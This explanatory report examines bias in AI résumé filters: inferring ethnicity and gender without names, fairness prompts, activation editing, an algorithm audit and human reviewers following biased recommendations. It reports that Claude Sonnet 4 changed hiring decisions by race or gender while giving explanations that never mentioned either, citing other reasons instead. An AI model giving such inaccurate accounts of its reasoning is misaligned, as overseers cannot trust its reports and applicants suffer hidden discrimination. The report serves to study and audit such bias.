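In *Beyond the Name* (September 2026), Chen and Xiao measured how much a model can infer about ethnicity from résumés without names. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. One was a control, and the other 30 used community work, activities and interests to suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Earlier research had found that languages were the main clue to ethnicity, so every version listed English as the only language.

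Nine open-weight models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but their success rate with the faintest cues ranged from 8.6% to 69.0%, depending on the model.

Chen and Xiao also had the models compare résumés in pairs. When the models had to choose one, they mostly picked whichever came first, and comparisons with Anglo résumés produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. This apparently severe discrimination disappeared when the models could declare a tie, which seven of the nine did at least 94% of the time.

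Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious. That is reasonable for a filter that scores applicants separately, because any consistent difference between minority and Anglo scores was below 0.13 points out of 100. It may not be reasonable for a filter that has to break ties. If the models received each pair in both orders, as the study's general procedure required, position alone can't explain the ratio, so either the applicant's background or some other difference in the wording must have influenced the choice.

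Gender is also easy to infer without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The table shows how well Gemini 3 Flash identified gender, measured by F1, a score that falls with both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Details left in the résumé | Score for identifying gender |
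|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

When 18 models scored the résumés separately, the men's versions scored higher on average than the women's in all four ethnic groups. But the details that signalled gender were stereotypes, such as building custom PCs for men and baking for women, so ordinary résumés would probably reveal less. A robotics club can also suggest technical skill, so the models may not have been responding only to gender. Some résumés mentioned volunteering at a mosque, which would also reveal the applicant's religion, but the study did not separate religion from ethnicity.

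An employer could delete all hobbies and volunteering from résumés, but it would lose some real information about applicants. It should also delete the same sections for everyone, because software that deletes only revealing passages could hurt the applicants whose passages it deletes. In the forced choices in *Beyond the Name*, résumés with a neutral section of additional information were chosen 64.8% of the time, apparently over copies without one.

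### Telling the model to be fair

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions against bias work under conditions closer to real hiring. They changed the names and pronouns on about 120 real résumés for IT jobs to suggest a Black or White man or woman, then asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four fairness instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another was a warning not to favor or penalize historically disadvantaged groups.

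With a simple prompt, most gaps were close to zero, although GPT-4o favored women by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The researchers then added details such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. These changes produced gaps in favor of Black and female candidates. The largest average gap, about 12 points, was by race. The largest average gender gap in the published tables was just under 8 points, again for GPT-4o.

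A small gap in acceptance rates can matter a lot when a filter accepts few candidates. Under one instruction, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of women and 6.3% of men. The gap is only 6.3 percentage points, but men were accepted at half the rate of women, an impact ratio of 0.50.

Diversity statements in the company descriptions don't seem to explain the preference. When Karvonen and Marks removed them from Meta's description, gaps of similar size remained. Every prompt included a fairness instruction, so the experiment didn't measure how large the gaps would have been without one. The instructions may have reduced the gaps somewhat, but they didn't eliminate them.

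Giving the model a fair-minded role is no more dependable. Keita and colleagues found that telling models to act as a senior HR expert instead of an ordinary recruiter widened the gender gap in salary estimates for some and narrowed it for others.

Requiring the model to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when signs of race or gender changed. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé, giving Baker's "outdated resume format" as one reason. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation before the decision reduced the differences between groups in some models and increased them in others.

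### Altering the model internally

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing how the model represents race and gender while it reads. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. Some information about gender lies along a direction in these numbers, with text about men tending toward one end and text about women toward the other. The method moves every applicant to the middle:

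1. Run the model on invented scenarios about men and women, and average the activations for each gender at every layer of the model.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the gender direction. Divide each number by its usual spread, so that naturally large values don't dominate, and scale the result to a length of 1.
3. Find where the two averages lie along this direction, and calculate the midpoint between them.
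4. When the model reads a résumé, move each activation to that midpoint while leaving everything outside the gender direction unchanged.

If *v* is an activation, *u* is the gender direction and *b* is the midpoint, the edited activation is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the women's average along the direction is 3 and the men's is 1, so the midpoint is 2. If part of a résumé produces a value of 2.8, the edit subtracts 0.8 along that direction to bring it to the midpoint. Karvonen and Marks made the same edit for race at the same time.

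The table gives the resulting gender gaps, averaged over the four fairness instructions. Positive numbers mean that the model accepted more women.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's description | With Meta's description, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

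The edit greatly reduced the largest gap, but the averages make it look more reliable than it was. For Gemma 3 12B, women's lead under one instruction grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. Under another, a 0.5-point lead for women became a 3.2-point lead for men, and these opposite gaps partly canceled out in the average. Some of these changes could be due to chance because there were so few résumés. Still, an employer normally uses one instruction, so it should test that one.

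The edit also reduced a preference for applicants affiliated with historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction. This suggests that the edit can work on proxies as well as names. The researchers did not run a similar test with women's colleges.

On a general-knowledge exam, the edit lowered scores by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The exam doesn't measure whether the edited model still picks the better-qualified applicant, so an employer would have to test that separately. The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. With Meta's description, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%.

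The method requires access to the model's activations, which an employer usually doesn't have when it rents a commercial model. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for race and gender. Age could be harder to edit out because it correlates with experience, which an employer may legitimately want to consider.

### Searching for a fairer model before use

pymetrics, the vendor whose applicants play assessment games, tried to remove disparities while developing its classifiers. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe the process. The company didn't give its models anyone's gender or race during training. It then tested each model on a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, who had stated their gender and race.

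Pymetrics' software searched for a combination of game features that predicted well and produced small differences between groups. A model could go into use only if every group's impact ratio was at least 0.8, both when the top half of the test group passed and when only the top 30% did. If no model qualified, pymetrics could work with the client to choose different employees as examples of success, or abandon the model.

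In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University audited this process. The auditors inspected the source code and records from seven completed projects, including the full data from one. They checked whether the software calculated the ratios correctly and whether the models used demographic data directly. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data a client would supply.

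pymetrics' software didn't prevent an employee from uploading a model without testing it. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. The auditors also checked whether missing data affected the result, because some groups skipped games more often than others. Filling the gaps in different ways did not substantially change the result, and the model they tested still met the four-fifths rule at a cutoff that passed only the top 20%.

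The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, but the audit's scope was narrow. By agreement, they did not question the four-fifths rule or examine groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women. They also did not test whether the games predicted job performance or check how models performed after release. The company's own tests did not cover age or religion. pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, which received the money before the auditors delivered their findings. Four pymetrics employees coauthored the paper, though the auditors kept control of the methods and results.

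Bommasani and colleagues later found low impact ratios at some positions, more often by race than by gender. This doesn't contradict the audit, because pymetrics' test group came from people who had applied for many different jobs. Suppose a model passes 70% of people who take risks in the games and 40% of people who don't. Men and women in the test group are equally likely to take risks, but the applicants for one job are different:

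| | Men who take risks | Women who take risks | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test group | 50% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |
| Applicants for the job | 80% | 20% | 64% | 46% | 0.72 |

Both rows show the same model, but it fails the four-fifths test with the real applicants. pymetrics said it retested models after release and replaced any that failed, but the audit did not cover that process.

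A fairness test can also mislead when the data behind it are biased. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) describes research on age discrimination in hiring, in which Sariola and colleagues adjusted the training data so that each age group had the same share of successful applicants. The resulting classifiers looked fair by standard measures, but a 10-point disparity remained once they corrected the biased outcomes in the test data.

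### Changing the criteria

Sometimes the simplest remedy is to drop a requirement. In the earlier career-gap example, the rule lowered women's impact ratio to 0.67 even though gaps were unrelated to ability. Removing the rule would raise the ratio to 1.00 and admit equally capable people.

An employer could test whether a rule against career gaps predicts performance by suspending it for a trial period, then comparing how well people hired with and without gaps do the job. Past records are less useful if recruiters made exceptions only for outstanding candidates with gaps.

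With a learned filter, the employer or vendor can build several versions and compare them. Suppose three versions produce these results when tested on 100 employees whose performance is known:

| Version | Employees classified correctly | Women's impact ratio among applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A: all information | 72% | 0.74 |
| B: no career gaps | 72% | 0.88 |
| C: no career gaps or management experience | 66% | 0.95 |

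B is as accurate as A and passes women and men at more equal rates, so the employer has little reason to keep A. Such alternatives matter under US disparate-impact law. C appears to be less accurate, but with only 100 employees, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about nine points. Comparing the versions on the same people gives a more precise answer, but the employer may still need more data to tell whether management experience helps.

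Biased performance ratings can make a biased filter look valid, so the employer should check each version of the filter against ratings and at least one other measure, such as completed work.

### Relying on a person to catch the bias

According to a survey described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools say they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the software.

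Wilson, Sim and colleagues ran an experiment about race with 528 people, described in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI system. The candidates were equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

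Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations were neutral. They followed moderately biased recommendations whichever group these favored. When the bias was severe, they still chose the AI's preferred candidates about 90% of the time, HRD reports.

The candidates were all men, so the experiment didn't test whether people would follow a bias against women as readily. Reviewers might also notice an age bias more easily if every recommended candidate were under 30. But the results give an employer no reason to assume that a recruiter will correct a biased filter.

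One possible safeguard is to hide the filter's recommendation until the reviewer has made a first choice. Reviewers made equal choices without AI, which suggests that this might help, although they could still change their minds after seeing the recommendation. It would not help applicants whose résumés the reviewer never opens.

### Adjusting a filter by group

Several of these remedies require comparing results by gender or race. People disagree about what an employer may do with that information.

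Setting a separate cutoff for each group is the most direct way to equalize pass rates. Suppose a filter's cutoff is 60, and 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass. Lowering the women's cutoff to 55 might let 50 women pass, but a woman who scored 57 would pass while a man with the same score failed. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

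Choosing between versions of a filter is easier to defend, because all applicants face the same model and cutoff. Critics cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* to object that the choice still takes gender or race into account. But the Supreme Court's opinion in that case allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Choosing a model before anyone applies fits that description better than New Haven's decision to cancel existing results.

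Even so, choosing the fairer version may carry some legal risk if it is less accurate. The pymetrics auditors warned that giving up accuracy to meet a standard stricter than existing regulations require, such as equal results for combinations of race and gender, could lead to a dispute.

The ethical disagreement is partly about whether the score can be trusted. If biased ratings have lowered all women's scores by about five points, a single cutoff holds women to a higher standard than men, and a lower cutoff for women could correct that. But the employer rarely knows the size of the error, and it won't be the same for every woman. A uniform adjustment will help some women whom the filter never underrated and disadvantage men with the same ability. Correcting the ratings or dropping the faulty criterion, where possible, avoids this problem.

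People also disagree about language models that favor women and Black candidates. Title VII protects men as well as women, and an employer may not want the preference. Yet with Meta's description in the prompt, GPT-4o favored women by 4.6 points even under the instruction that explicitly prohibited favoring disadvantaged groups. One commenter on *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought*, an online post about this pattern, suggested that it might be in line with AI developers' aims, since much of the pressure on them comes from people who support affirmative action.

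### An audit sequence for employers

An employer can combine these checks into a routine:

1. Before using the filter, read its fixed rules and knockout questions, looking for age limits, career-gap rules and questions about Saturday work. Then run matched-résumé tests for gender, age and religion with the actual instructions and company description. Include pairs in which one candidate is clearly better qualified, to check validity. The method developed by Yashwant and colleagues also includes unsuitable candidates, because a filter can discriminate by wrongly promoting people as well as by wrongly rejecting them.

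2. Once applications arrive, compare selection rates separately for each job, at the cutoff that job really uses. Report the number of people in each group and the number whose group is unknown. Have someone who can't see the scores read a random sample of rejected applications. If 300 of them contain no qualified applicant, the true share among all rejected applications is probably below 1%. Draw separate samples for women and older applicants if the employer wants to make the same claim about them.

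3. After any change to the model, instructions, company description, résumé parser or cutoff, rerun the original matched résumés and compare the results with the previous run. Vendors may update their models without being asked, so the employer should require notice of updates in the contract. Yashwant and colleagues automated the production of test résumés because writing them by hand is too slow for filters that change often. They also found that scores and shortlists can look acceptable while a measure of rank changes gives a borderline result, so the employer should decide in advance which measures would make it stop using the filter.
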